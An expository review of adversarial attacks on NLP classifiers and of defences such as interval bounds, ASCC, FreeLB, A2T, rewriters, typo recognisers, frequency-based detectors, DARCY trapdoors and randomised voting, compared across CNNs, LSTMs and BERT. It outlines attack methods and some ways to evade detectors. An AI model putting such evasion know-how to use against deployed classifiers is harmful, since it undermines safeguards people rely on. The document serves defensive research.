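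In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) used a wider range of questions and newer models. They placed about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before questions from four benchmarks covering facts, science and other academic subjects. They made ten such passages without trying to find harmful ones, and asked each question 20 times with the added text and 20 times without it.

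If $\Delta_i$ is the change in accuracy on question $i$, averaged over the ten passages, they measure

$$\text{average change}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Delta_i, \qquad \text{instability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|.$$

If accuracy falls from 80% to 40% on one question and rises from 40% to 80% on another, the average change is zero, but the instability is 40 points.

The next table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. All figures are percentage points, and the last two columns subtract the estimated variation without added text. These models did little or no reasoning before answering.

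| Model | Average change | Instability | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The nonsense lowered accuracy on some questions and raised it on others, so average accuracy barely moved for most models. The affected questions differed from one model to another. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between models' accuracy changes was 0.00, and the lists of worst-affected questions overlapped only slightly more than random lists would. A question's ambiguity didn't predict the changes. A model's uncertainty gave some indication of how much its accuracy would change, but not whether it would rise or fall.

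This instability complicates the evidence for universal phrases. An attack success rate based on originally correct answers counts those that became wrong by chance but not wrong answers that became right. The mathematics test had a similar problem. R1's error rate was only 1.5%, so it had little room to improve and any instability would appear mostly as extra errors. A random-phrase control, like the one Xu and colleagues used, would account for this. Zhang and colleagues also found that more reasoning partly reduced the instability, while longer passages tended to increase it.

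Distracting text does far more damage when it relates to the specific problem. *DAGGER* (2026) reports losses of 14.2 to 19.9 points for reasoning models when mathematics problems contained irrelevant details, even though these models wrote about five times as much as standard models. Across models, the most harmful details gave quantities for people or things related to those in the question. A fixed sentence can't mention the right people or things in every problem, so an attacker would have to write new distractions for each one.

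## Why might a defence built for transformers not help a CNN or an LSTM?

Researchers now test most defences against altered text on BERT and its relatives. Saying that such a defence doesn't help a CNN or an LSTM could mean that it can't run on that network, that it runs but protects less, or just that nobody has tried it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) sorts twelve defences against word swaps by what each one requires. Only two depend on a particular architecture. The other ten, including several designed for BERT, can in principle run on a CNN or an LSTM. But all the paper's experiments use BERT, so the results don't show how much the ten would help other networks.

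### A guarantee that depends on the architecture

The two exceptions both use interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for every number in the network. Teams led by Robin Jia and Po-Sen Huang used it in 2019 to certify small CNNs and LSTMs against synonym swaps. This defence suits the simpler networks and is hard to extend to transformers, which is the reverse of the case in this section's title.

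The method first draws a box around the vectors of a word and its permitted synonyms, using the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. It then works out, layer by layer, how low and how high each unit's value could go for any point in the box. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of permitted swaps can change the prediction.

Suppose a unit computes $z=\sum_j w_jx_j+b$. To find its lowest possible value, the method takes the lower limit of every input with a positive weight and the upper limit of every input with a negative one. The highest value uses the opposite limits, so the width of the range is

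$$u_z-\ell_z=\sum_j |w_j|\,(u_j-\ell_j),$$

where $\ell$ and $u$ are the lower and upper limits.

In this invented example, "clever" has the vector $(2,1)$ and "canny" has $(1,2)$. The network has two units and classifies a text as positive if the final score is above zero.

| Quantity | "clever" | "canny" | Range from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
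| $h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1)$ | 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| $h_2=\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2-3)$ | 2 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Score $=h_1-h_2+0.5$ | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 to 3.5 |

Both words give a positive score, and no point in the box scores below 0.5, but the method's range extends below zero, so it can't certify the text. A score of −1.5 would need $h_1$ to be 1, which happens only when both inputs are at their lowest, and $h_2$ to be 3, which happens only when both are at their highest. The method doesn't rule out this impossible combination because it keeps a separate range for each unit.

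This error can grow with depth. If each unit's absolute weights added up to 2, each layer could double the width of the ranges, and twelve layers could make them 4,096 times as wide. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, conclude that the method suits shallow networks but often fails to use the full capacity of deeper ones. Training can keep the ranges narrow, but this tends to make the network less accurate on unaltered text.

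Self-attention adds another difficulty because it multiplies numbers computed from the same words. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, its square lies between 0 and 1, but a method that treats the two factors as independent gives a range of −1 to 1.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, credit Shi and colleagues (2020) with the first verification method for transformers, which uses similar bounds. But their comparison of defences on SNLI has no result for interval bounds on BERT, because it was still unclear whether the method could be used on BERT. Li and colleagues list Shi's method but give no results for it. A larger benchmark from 2025, described below, includes no certified defences, so it provides no evidence that interval bounds have become practical for models of BERT's size. Other guarantees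 rely on random changes to the input and don't require knowledge of the architecture.

### One defence on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT

Several defences without guarantees also train the network on shifted word vectors, but they differ in which shifts they allow. FreeLB, published in 2020, allows any shift up to a fixed size. During training, it repeatedly moves the vectors in the direction that raises the loss, and the network learns to answer correctly anyway:

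$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),y\big)\right].$$

Here $X$ contains the text's word vectors, $\delta$ is the shift, $\epsilon$ is its maximum size and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The formula works for any network that takes word vectors as input. Miyato and colleagues used a similar method on text classifiers in 2017, before BERT existed.

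Dong and colleagues argue that a simple distance limit describes synonyms poorly. In the example above, a circle around "clever" that is large enough to include "canny" also includes $(3,0)$, which lies in the opposite direction and may be nowhere near a synonym. Their own defence, adversarial sparse convex combination (ASCC), considers only mixtures of a word and its synonyms:

$$\hat v(x_i)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,v(s_j),\qquad w_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_{ij}=1,$$

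where $s_j$ runs through the word and its permitted synonyms. For "clever" and "canny", these mixtures are the points on the straight line between the two vectors. The search for the most harmful mixture also favours weights concentrated on a single word, because a real text can't contain half of one synonym and half of another.

Dong and colleagues tested ASCC on IMDB film reviews with all three architectures. The table shows percentage accuracy on unaltered reviews and then under the genetic attack. The "most harmful swap" method uses gradients to estimate which synonym would do the most damage, then trains on that synonym.

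| Training method | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2 → 7.0 | 88.5 → 1.0 | 92.2 → 16.4 |
| Shifts within a fixed distance | 84.5 → 36.7 | 84.6 → 20.1 | – |
| Most harmful swap | 80.3 → 51.2 | 83.2 → 72.5 | – |
| Interval bounds | 81.0 → 75.0 | 76.8 → 64.7 | – |
| ASCC | 81.7 → 78.2 | 82.5 → 79.0 | 77.5 → 70.2 |

ASCC raised accuracy under attack by 71 points for the CNN, 78 for the LSTM and 54 for BERT. BERT had less to gain because it was more robust to begin with, but it still ended up with the lowest accuracy under attack. It also lost more accuracy on unaltered reviews, almost 15 points compared with about six for each of the other two. This is the most direct comparison of the three architectures, and it does not support the idea that defences that help BERT help simpler networks less. But it covers only one defence, one dataset and one attack, so the direct evidence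 is limited.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern with Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble, which trains on random mixtures of a word, its synonyms and their synonyms. On IMDB, the defence raised accuracy under the genetic attack from 2% or less to over 76% for both a CNN and an LSTM. On SNLI, it raised accuracy from under 10% to about 75% for Decomposable Attention, a much smaller model than BERT, and from about 20% to just over 60% for BERT.

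Interval bounds worked better on the CNN than on the LSTM. The CNN had a single layer of filters, and keeping each filter's highest score can't produce a range wider than the widest input range. An LSTM updates its memory at every word of the review, so the ranges had to pass through up to 300 updates in this test. That could explain the gap, though Dong and colleagues didn't investigate it.

Whether the CNN or the LSTM does better also depends on the attack. After training on the most harmful swap, the LSTM scored 21 points higher than the CNN under the genetic attack, but under PWWS the CNN scored 74.1% and the LSTM 66.7%.

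In all these ASCC results, the defence and the attack used the same synonym lists, which favours the defence. Li and colleagues also gave them different lists, since a real defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will choose. Under TextFooler, BERT with ASCC scored 28.2% on AG's News with different lists, compared with 39.0% when the lists matched. On IMDB, with different lists, ASCC raised BERT's accuracy only from 10.3% to 19.4% under TextFooler and from 5.8% to 11.0% under BERT-Attack.

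The results for ASCC with BERT on IMDB therefore range from 11.0% to 70.2%, a far larger gap than the one between architectures in the table. The tests used different attacks as well as different synonym lists, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gap. The CNN and the LSTM might lose just as much protection in the harder test.

### How large should the shifts be?

A defence can also appear to fail on a new architecture because its settings don't suit that architecture. Li and colleagues found that researchers had been using FreeLB with shifts that were too small, even for BERT. On AG's News, raising the limit on their size, $\epsilon$, from 0.01 to 1 increased BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 30.5% to 45.8%.

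Removing the limit altogether gave the same result as setting it to 1, because the number of steps also restricts the shift. If each step has size $\alpha$, then after $t$ steps

$$\|\delta_t\|\le t\alpha.$$

Li and colleagues called the version without a limit FreeLB++. It was most accurate on unaltered text with five steps, and most accurate under attack with 30. In their main test, FreeLB++ scored 51.5% under TextFooler on AG's News, compared with 31.6% for the original FreeLB and 19.1% for undefended BERT. On IMDB, the scores were 45.3%, 29.4% and 10.3%.

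The best perturbation size probably depends on how far apart a network's word vectors are, so a CNN or an LSTM would need its own search for good settings. Dong and colleagues tried several distances between 0.1 and 1 on their CNN and LSTM and reported the best result, but the gains were much smaller than with ASCC. They don't appear to have tried removing the distance limit, which helped BERT most.

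### What pre-training adds

BERT loses much of its ordinary accuracy under ASCC, which suggests one reason why some defences are specific to pre-trained models. BERT already has useful features when fine-tuning begins, and training on difficult altered vectors may overwrite some of them. Robust informative fine-tuning, a 2021 method, is designed to prevent this by training the model to keep the information in its pre-trained features.

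A CNN trained from scratch has no such features, so this kind of defence has nothing to preserve. This is probably the best reason to expect a defence built for transformers not to help a simpler network. But the CNN also doesn't have the problem the defence is meant to solve, so it isn't necessarily less protected without it.

InfoBERT, from 2020, is meant to filter unhelpful information out of a model's features. Li and colleagues classify it as independent of architecture, so a developer could presumably apply it to a CNN. It is less clear whether the filtering would help if the features came from a small training set rather than pre-training.

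InfoBERT's results on BERT were also modest. On AG's News, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.1% to 31.8%, almost the same as FreeLB. On IMDB, it reached only 19.2%, about ten points below FreeLB, which doesn't need pre-trained features. So a CNN that couldn't use InfoBERT would not be missing the most effective defence.

CNNs and LSTMs can benefit from a simpler kind of pre-training, since many start with ready-made word vectors. Dong and colleagues froze word vectors from ASCC training and trained new networks on top of them in the ordinary way. Under the genetic attack, the LSTM scored 73.4%, compared with 7.9% with ordinary GloVe vectors, and the CNN scored 72.0%, compared with 8.6%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by 4.4 points for the LSTM and 2.2 for the CNN. Much of the protection was therefore in the word vectors, and the simpler networks could use it without special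 training.

### Training on one model's mistakes

Adversarial training on actual word swaps also depends on which model the swaps were made to fool. CNNs and LSTMs misclassified only about a third of the edited texts that Yuan and colleagues made against the BERT family on AG's News. A CNN would therefore classify most of BERT's adversarial examples correctly before training on them, and they might cover few of its own weak points.

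A developer can avoid this by generating new examples for each network. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made this cheaper with a method called Attacking to Training, or A2T. Instead of deleting each word in turn, as TextFooler does, A2T ranks all the words with one gradient calculation:

$$I(x_i)=\left\|\nabla_{e_i}L(\theta,x,y)\right\|_1,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector of word $x_i$. It then replaces the most important words with synonyms and uses a small transformer to check that the sentence keeps a similar meaning. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

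Yoo and Qi first trained each model normally for one pass through the data. Before each of three further passes, they generated new adversarial examples, numbering about 20% of the training set, and added them to the training data. The ranking formula requires only gradients, so the same procedure should work on a CNN or an LSTM, but they tested it only on BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows percentage attack success rates before and after A2T training.

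| Dataset | BERT, A2T's own attack | BERT, TextFooler | RoBERTa, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9 → 12.7 | 85.0 → 66.0 | 95.2 → 82.4 |
| MR | 20.9 → 13.2 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 94.4 → 91.0 |
| Yelp | 25.4 → 11.5 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 74.5 → 68.7 |
| SNLI | 53.3 → 15.6 | 97.5 → 92.2 | 96.7 → 91.4 |

The training protected BERT well against the attack used in training, but much less against TextFooler. On Yelp, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often after the training than before. TextFooler also allows looser word swaps, some of which probably change the correct answer, so we should not expect any defence to stop all of them.

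The same training can also have opposite effects on two transformers. Another version of A2T uses BERT to generate replacement words. On IMDB, training with this version raised TextFooler's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 88.2%, but cut its success rate against RoBERTa from 95.2% to 72.9%. A good result on one transformer is therefore weak evidence even about other transformers.

Yoo and Qi also tested the A2T-trained BERT on 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled the ordinary BERT on IMDB. It classified 94% of them correctly, but TextFooler still succeeded 66% of the time when it generated new examples against the A2T-trained model.

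Even the 94% may overstate the effect of the defence, because more than half of Yuan and colleagues' edits failed on a second, undefended model with the same architecture. Yoo and Qi would have needed to test the same examples on a second, normally trained BERT to measure how much the adversarial training contributed.

*LimeAttack* reports a small test of retraining a CNN on the film-review sentences in MR plus 1,000 adversarial examples. The attack's success rate fell only from 38.2% to 35.1%, while accuracy on unaltered text rose from 80.3% to 81.5%.

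Adversarial training also did little for BERT on the same dataset, so the CNN's result gives no reason to think its architecture was the cause. With A2T training, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 29.2% to 25.7%, though the comparison isn't exact because the training methods differed. Yoo and Qi's training also did little against TextFooler on MR. MR is one of the smaller datasets, with about 9,000 training sentences, which may limit what a model can learn from altered examples.

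Other results show that adversarial training can protect a CNN well. When Zhou and colleagues used it on IMDB, the CNN scored 72.0% under the genetic attack and the LSTM scored 32.0%. But on AG's News the LSTM did slightly better than the CNN, with 78.8% against 75.3%, so its poor result on IMDB isn't a general weakness of LSTMs. IMDB reviews are several times longer than news items, so an attacker has more words to change and the LSTM has to carry information across a longer text.

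### A benchmark of general defences, tested only on transformers

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) extended the 2021 benchmark to six datasets, covering sentiment, paraphrase, inference and common-sense questions. They chose defences that don't depend on the network's architecture or on knowing the attacker's synonyms. But all four models in their benchmark (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3) are transformers. They left out generative language models because the two they tried were less accurate on unaltered text.

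The most effective defences changed how the model turned its scores into probabilities during training. A classifier gives each label $c$ a score $z_c$ and normally converts the scores with the softmax function. Temperature scaling first divides them by a number $T$:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

If two labels have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets a probability of 98% when $T=1$ but only 60% when $T=10$. A model trained with $T=10$ must therefore separate the scores much more widely to reach the same confidence. Raina and colleagues proposed this as a defence in 2024. Wang and Lin's version, TTSO++, also raises the temperature when the model is uncertain:

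$$T=10+0.5\,H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. With two labels, the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature only varies from 10 to about 10.35.

The table shows percentage accuracy under TextFooler on film-review sentences from SST-2. Label smoothing trains the model to be less than fully confident in the correct label, and the adversarial version adapts how it spreads the remaining probability.

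| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| FreeLB | 8.6 | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5 | 23.5 | 15.8 |
| Fixed temperature of 10 | 41.6 | 45.6 | 55.0 |
| TTSO++ | 43.3 | 48.9 | 56.1 |

Almost all of the gain came from the high fixed temperature. Both temperature methods also did far better than FreeLB on paraphrase detection and somewhat better on inference, but their advantage was small on common-sense questions. On one set of these questions, TTSO++ raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler only from 58.0% to 63.0%. The temperature methods added at most about 10% to training time, while FreeLB took two to three times as long as ordinary training.

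Some of the gain may come from making the attack's search harder rather than making the model's decisions more robust. If a model is trained at a temperature of 10 but its scores are later converted to probabilities at the usual temperature of 1, its confidence will often be almost 100%, and a single word swap may hardly change the confidence score that TextFooler uses to choose its edits. Wang and Lin cite earlier work that calls this kind of effect an "illusion of robustness", and they argue that temperature training avoids it. An attack that uses only the predicted label, such as LimeAttack, would be a useful check.

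FreeLB's poor results here also contrast with its clear gains in the 2021 benchmark, even though both benchmarks included BERT. Li and colleagues limited the attacks to 10% or 30% of the words, depending on the dataset, while Wang and Lin used the attacks' default settings. The datasets and training settings also differed. A CNN's result from one study therefore can't be compared fairly with BERT's from another.

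Temperature training needs only the scores for each label, which CNNs and LSTMs also produce. A fair test would train all three architectures on the same data with and without the high temperature, choose settings separately for each, and run a new attack against each trained model.

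## Which defences carry over to other models and other tasks?

Temperature training, like adversarial training, changes the classifier itself, so a developer has to repeat it for every model and task. A defence that changes the text before classification, or combines several of the classifier's predictions, can avoid this and work with any of the three architectures. It may still fail on a new task, and some apparent tests of transfer retrain part of the defence each time.

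An attacker who knows how a defence will change the text can look for edits that survive the change, so tests using an attack that ignores the defence may make the defence look stronger than it is.

### Undoing the substitutions

Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained T5, a transformer that turns one text into another, to reverse word swaps. They call the resulting rewriter ATINTER. To make training data, they ran TextFooler against a BERT sentiment classifier. TextFooler changes one word at a time, so each attack on a text $x$ produces a series of versions $\hat{x}_1, \hat{x}_2, \dots, \hat{x}_k$. They trained the rewriter $T$ so that

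$$T(\hat{x}_i)=x \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad T(x)=x.$$

The second condition teaches it to leave ordinary text alone. The classifier then reads the rewritten text, and its own weights stay the same.

The table shows how this one rewriter, trained on SST-2, performed with other models and datasets. "Attacks resisted" is 100% minus TextFooler's success rate. All figures are percentages, given first without the rewriter and then with it.

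| Classifier and dataset | Accuracy on unaltered text | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 92.4 → 92.0 | 4.8 → 24.0 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 94.1 → 93.7 | 5.0 → 25.1 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.0 → 89.5 | 2.9 → 17.8 |
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 91.1 → 90.4 | 4.2 → 19.0 |
| BERT, MR | 84.2 → 84.2 | 10.7 → 29.3 |
| BERT, AG's News | 94.2 → 93.1 | 18.2 → 30.8 |
| BERT, MNLI | 83.5 → 83.2 | 1.1 → 2.8 |

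The rewriter carried over well to other transformers, but Gupta and colleagues didn't test a CNN or an LSTM. TextFooler draws its replacements from the same set of word vectors whatever model it attacks, so the rewriter would probably give those networks some protection too.

The sentiment rewriter carried over less well to other tasks. On AG's News, it gained 12.6 points, about a quarter of the 54.8 gained by a rewriter trained on that dataset. On MNLI, it gained 1.7 points, about a ninth of the 15.0 gained by a rewriter trained on MNLI.

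The MR result looks better, and beats the 21.1% from a rewriter trained on MR. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to SST-2's larger training set. Overlap may also have helped, because SST and MR draw their sentences from the same collection of film reviews, so the rewriter may have already learned to restore some of the test sentences.

They also tried training a rewriter without any task. They took 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, replaced 15% of the words with near neighbours and taught T5 to restore the originals. On SST-2, this raised the share of attacks resisted from 4.8% to only 9.6%. Making the rewriter larger helped much more. Averaged over five attacks, BERT resisted 20.4% without a rewriter, 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter version and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter version.

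TextFooler could query the rewriter and classifier together without limit, so these results already account for some adaptation to the defence. But Gupta and colleagues didn't try an attack designed to fool the rewriter. They expect such an attack to be difficult because an attacker can't see the rewriter's scores. The rewriter also slows classification, which takes 95 milliseconds per text compared with 22 for a defence that only modifies BERT's last layer.

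### Correcting misspellings

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) uses a small LSTM to predict the intended words before the text reaches the classifier. The LSTM receives each word's first letter, last letter and counts of the letters in between, without their order, so swapping two inner letters doesn't change its input. For words outside its 10,000-word vocabulary, it can keep the original spelling, use a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

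The next table shows accuracy on SST before and after an attacker adds the most damaging single typo. The defence here uses the neutral word.

| Classifier | No defence | With word recognition |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.3 → 45.8 | 88.3 → 75.0 |
| LSTM reading letters | 70.3 → 32.6 | 70.7 → 55.2 |
| LSTM reading words and letters | 80.5 → 56.6 | 79.5 → 61.5 |
| LSTM reading whole words | 79.2 → 58.6 | 80.1 → 63.2 |

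The defence raised BERT's score under attack by 29 points and the word-based LSTM's by only five. A word-based model turns most misspellings into the same "unknown" marker, so an attacker has few options. BERT and letter-based models treat each misspelling as a different input, which gives an attacker many more.

Pruthi and colleagues define a recogniser's sensitivity as the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of misspellings tried. For models that read letters or word pieces, sensitivity was 11.3% when the recogniser replaced unknown words with a neutral word and 30.3% when it passed them through. The pass-through recogniser got fewer words wrong (6.9% against 10.6%), but BERT did slightly worse with it under attack, at 73.0%. Limiting the attacker's choices can therefore matter more than correcting every word.

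The method also worked for paraphrase detection. On 200 MRPC examples, two typos cut BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 31.0%, and the neutral-word defence raised it to 82.5%. However, the defence lowered accuracy on unaltered text by five points because it changed some correctly spelt names. Pruthi and colleagues retrained the recogniser on MRPC, so the result doesn't show whether a recogniser trained for one task would work on another.

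*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tested the word recogniser against a stronger attack, which allowed a typo in every word as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. This gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions. The attack tried only a small fraction of each text's possible versions, but it cut the average accuracy of BERT with a word recogniser from 78.2% to 35.3% across six tasks.

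Their own defence groups the 100,000 most frequent words into clusters, putting many words that share a possible typo together. It then replaces each word with the most frequent member of its cluster, without trying to recover the intended word. For example, "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt". If "at" and "aunt" are in one cluster, the classifier gets the same input for all three spellings. Larger clusters make the text more stable but remove more information, so the method balances stability against information loss.

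Because many misspelt versions become identical, a computer can usually check every remaining possibility. If $\alpha$ is the encoding, $g$ the classifier and $B(x)$ all the permitted versions of $x$, the accuracy under the worst possible attack is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\big[g(\alpha(\tilde{x}))=y\big]\right],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. On SST-2, 66% of texts had only one possible encoding. This gives an exact guarantee for the permitted typos, even if the attacker knows the clusters.

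Jones and colleagues used the same clusters for all six tasks, although they chose the balance between stability and information on SST-2.

| Task | Ordinary BERT, no typos | Encoded BERT, no typos | Encoded BERT, worst typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 93.8 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 91.3 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 84.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
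| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 88.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Entailment (RTE) | 71.1 | 59.2 | 49.8 |

This is strong evidence that one defence can protect several tasks, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by an average of 10.1 points. The largest drop was 15.5 points, on MNLI, and accuracy on RTE under attack was no better than guessing between two labels. The developer must also train each classifier on encoded text. Any architecture can use the encodings, but Jones and colleagues tested only BERT. They expect the approach to extend to synonym swaps and say that inserted sentences would be harder to handle.

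### Rare words as a warning sign

Like TextFooler, other synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones, partly because most words in a text are common, while a synonym picked from a dictionary may be obscure. Classifiers are also trained on too few examples of rare words to learn much about them.

*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) reports that replacement words were rarer than the originals even when random words were swapped for random synonyms. On IMDB, the average natural logarithm of a word's frequency fell from 7.6 to 3.4 with random swaps and from 6.9 to 4.4 with the PWWS attack. The PWWS drop means that a typical replacement was about 12 times rarer than the original.

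Their detector replaces each rare word with its most frequent synonym or near neighbour and runs the classifier on both versions. If $X$ is the text received, $X'$ the version with commoner words and $y$ the label predicted for $X$, the detector flags the text when

$$f(X)_y-f(X')_y>\gamma.$$

A large drop in confidence suggests that the prediction depended on unusual words. Mozes and colleagues chose $\gamma$ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. In one example, PWWS had changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous", and the detector changed both back.

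They tested the method on all three architectures. The table gives accuracy after a PWWS attack, then after replacing the rare words. The last column shows how much the same replacements change accuracy on unaltered text, in percentage points.

| Classifier | IMDB | SST-2 | Unaltered IMDB / SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 10.2 → 70.2 | 28.1 → 58.1 | 0.0 / −1.8 |
| LSTM | 1.6 → 57.1 | 28.6 → 67.2 | +1.0 / −2.9 |
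| RoBERTa | 41.0 → 75.4 | 57.4 → 78.2 | −0.2 / −1.8 |

The simpler networks gained more than RoBERTa, though they started from lower accuracy. This is good evidence that a defence acting on the text can carry over between architectures. But both datasets concern sentiment, so the results don't show whether it carries over between tasks. A developer would also have to recount word frequencies for each new training set.

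Detection was less reliable on short texts. On SST-2, the F1 score for detecting PWWS attacks was about 64% for both the CNN and the LSTM. If the false-alarm rate stayed near 10%, the detector caught only about half of the altered texts.

An attacker could evade the detector by using only synonyms as common as the original words. In preliminary tests, Mozes and colleagues found that this restriction made the attacks much weaker because it left fewer replacements. They left open whether the detector would catch the attacks that still worked.

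A detector that learns from attacks may be harder to reuse. In *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations*, Huber, Kühn and colleagues (2022) estimated how much each word contributed to an LSTM's prediction, then trained a second model to recognise the patterns that PWWS attacks cause. On IMDB, a neural-network detector had an F1 of 0.96 when trained on IMDB, 0.71 when trained on Yelp and 0.42 when trained on SST-2. By the usual formula, flagging every text in a balanced test would give an F1 of 0.67, so the detector barely carried over between sentiment datasets. Huber and colleagues left transformers to future work.

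### Catching triggers

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, catch triggers by giving the classifier a weakness that they can monitor. They choose a "trapdoor" phrase for each label, such as "queen gambit" for positive, and add it to negative training texts that they relabel as positive. The classifier learns this false association along with the ordinary task. A gradient search for a trigger is then likely to find the trapdoor or something close to it. A second network, trained on the classifier's last layer, flags texts that produce the same response as a trapdoor.

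Le and colleagues tested DARCY with recurrent, CNN and BERT classifiers on four datasets covering sentiment, topic and whether a sentence is subjective. Against an attacker who didn't know about the trapdoors, its detection AUC was 99% in most cases (50% is chance), and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary texts on average. The classifier's F1 score rose by 0.34%.

These results support DARCY across models and tasks, but a developer can't simply move it to another classifier, because each classifier needs its own trapdoors and further training. The researchers also considered attackers who know that trapdoors exist and change their search to avoid them. They report that several trapdoors per label made the defence robust to attackers with different levels of knowledge. A phrase found on an unrelated classifier should be harder to catch, because no trapdoor influenced that search.

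Xu and colleagues, who found triggers for prompt-based classifiers using plain text, also tested a filter that needs no retraining. It deletes any word whose removal makes the text more probable, as measured by GPT-2. With five-token triggers, the filter reduced the attack success rate from 62.6% to 14.4% on SST and from 51.1% to 17.9% on hate speech. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by 2.5 points on SST and 5.0 points on hate speech, probably because the filter also deletes unusual but informative words.

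The filter worked on two tasks without training on either, but both tests used RoBERTa-based classifiers. It would probably work less well against triggers that resemble ordinary English. Arockiaraj and colleagues had already penalised phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability, which is close to what an attacker would need to do to evade the filter.

### Voting over random versions

A defender can also make many random versions of a text, classify each one and use the most common answer. An attacker then has to find a change that works on most of the versions. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces each word with one chosen at random from a list of up to 100 related words. Two synonyms have overlapping lists, so swapping one for the other changes only some of the possible versions.

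Let $g(X,c)$ be the share of random versions of text $X$ that the classifier gives label $c$, and let $q_i$ be the smallest overlap between the list for word $i$ and the list for any permitted synonym. If the attacker can replace every word, no combination of synonyms can change a label's share by more than

$$q_X=1-\prod_i q_i.$$

The prediction is safe if the correct label's lead over the runner-up is greater than $2q_X$. Suppose a text has two replaceable words with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90. Then $q_X$ is $1-0.95\times0.90=0.145$. A vote of 80% to 20% is safe, since the lead of 0.60 exceeds 0.29, but a vote of 60% to 40% isn't. In practice, the defender estimates the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee has a stated probability of error.

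The calculation uses only the classifier's answers. On IMDB, Ye and colleagues certified 81.16% of texts for a word-based CNN, 82.03% for a letter-based CNN and 87.35% for BERT. Earlier work using interval bounds had certified 79.74% for a CNN. Larger lists give more overlap but make the text less accurate. With 1,000 words per list instead of 100, the CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88.09% to 67.54%.

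SAFER's guarantee covers only synonyms on the defender's list. When Gupta and colleagues tested SAFER with BERT against TextFooler, it resisted only 8.7% of attacks on SST-2. On MR it resisted 3.7%, compared with 10.7% for BERT with no defence. They used lists of 30 words to save time, and TextFooler could choose words outside those lists.

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2021, hides random words instead of replacing them, so it needs no synonym list. If it hides a share $m$ of the words, it hides all $r$ altered words in about $m^r$ of the masked versions of a text. With five altered words, this is 59% when $m=0.9$ and 1% when $m=0.4$. *MaskPure* (2024) reports a trade-off between accuracy and robustness on AG's News. At a masking rate of 40%, accuracy was 96.2%, and more than half the texts remained correct after any one-word change. At 90%, accuracy fell to 91.1%, but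 more than half the texts remained correct after any change of up to five words. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same idea to models that rank documents, so the method can extend beyond classification.

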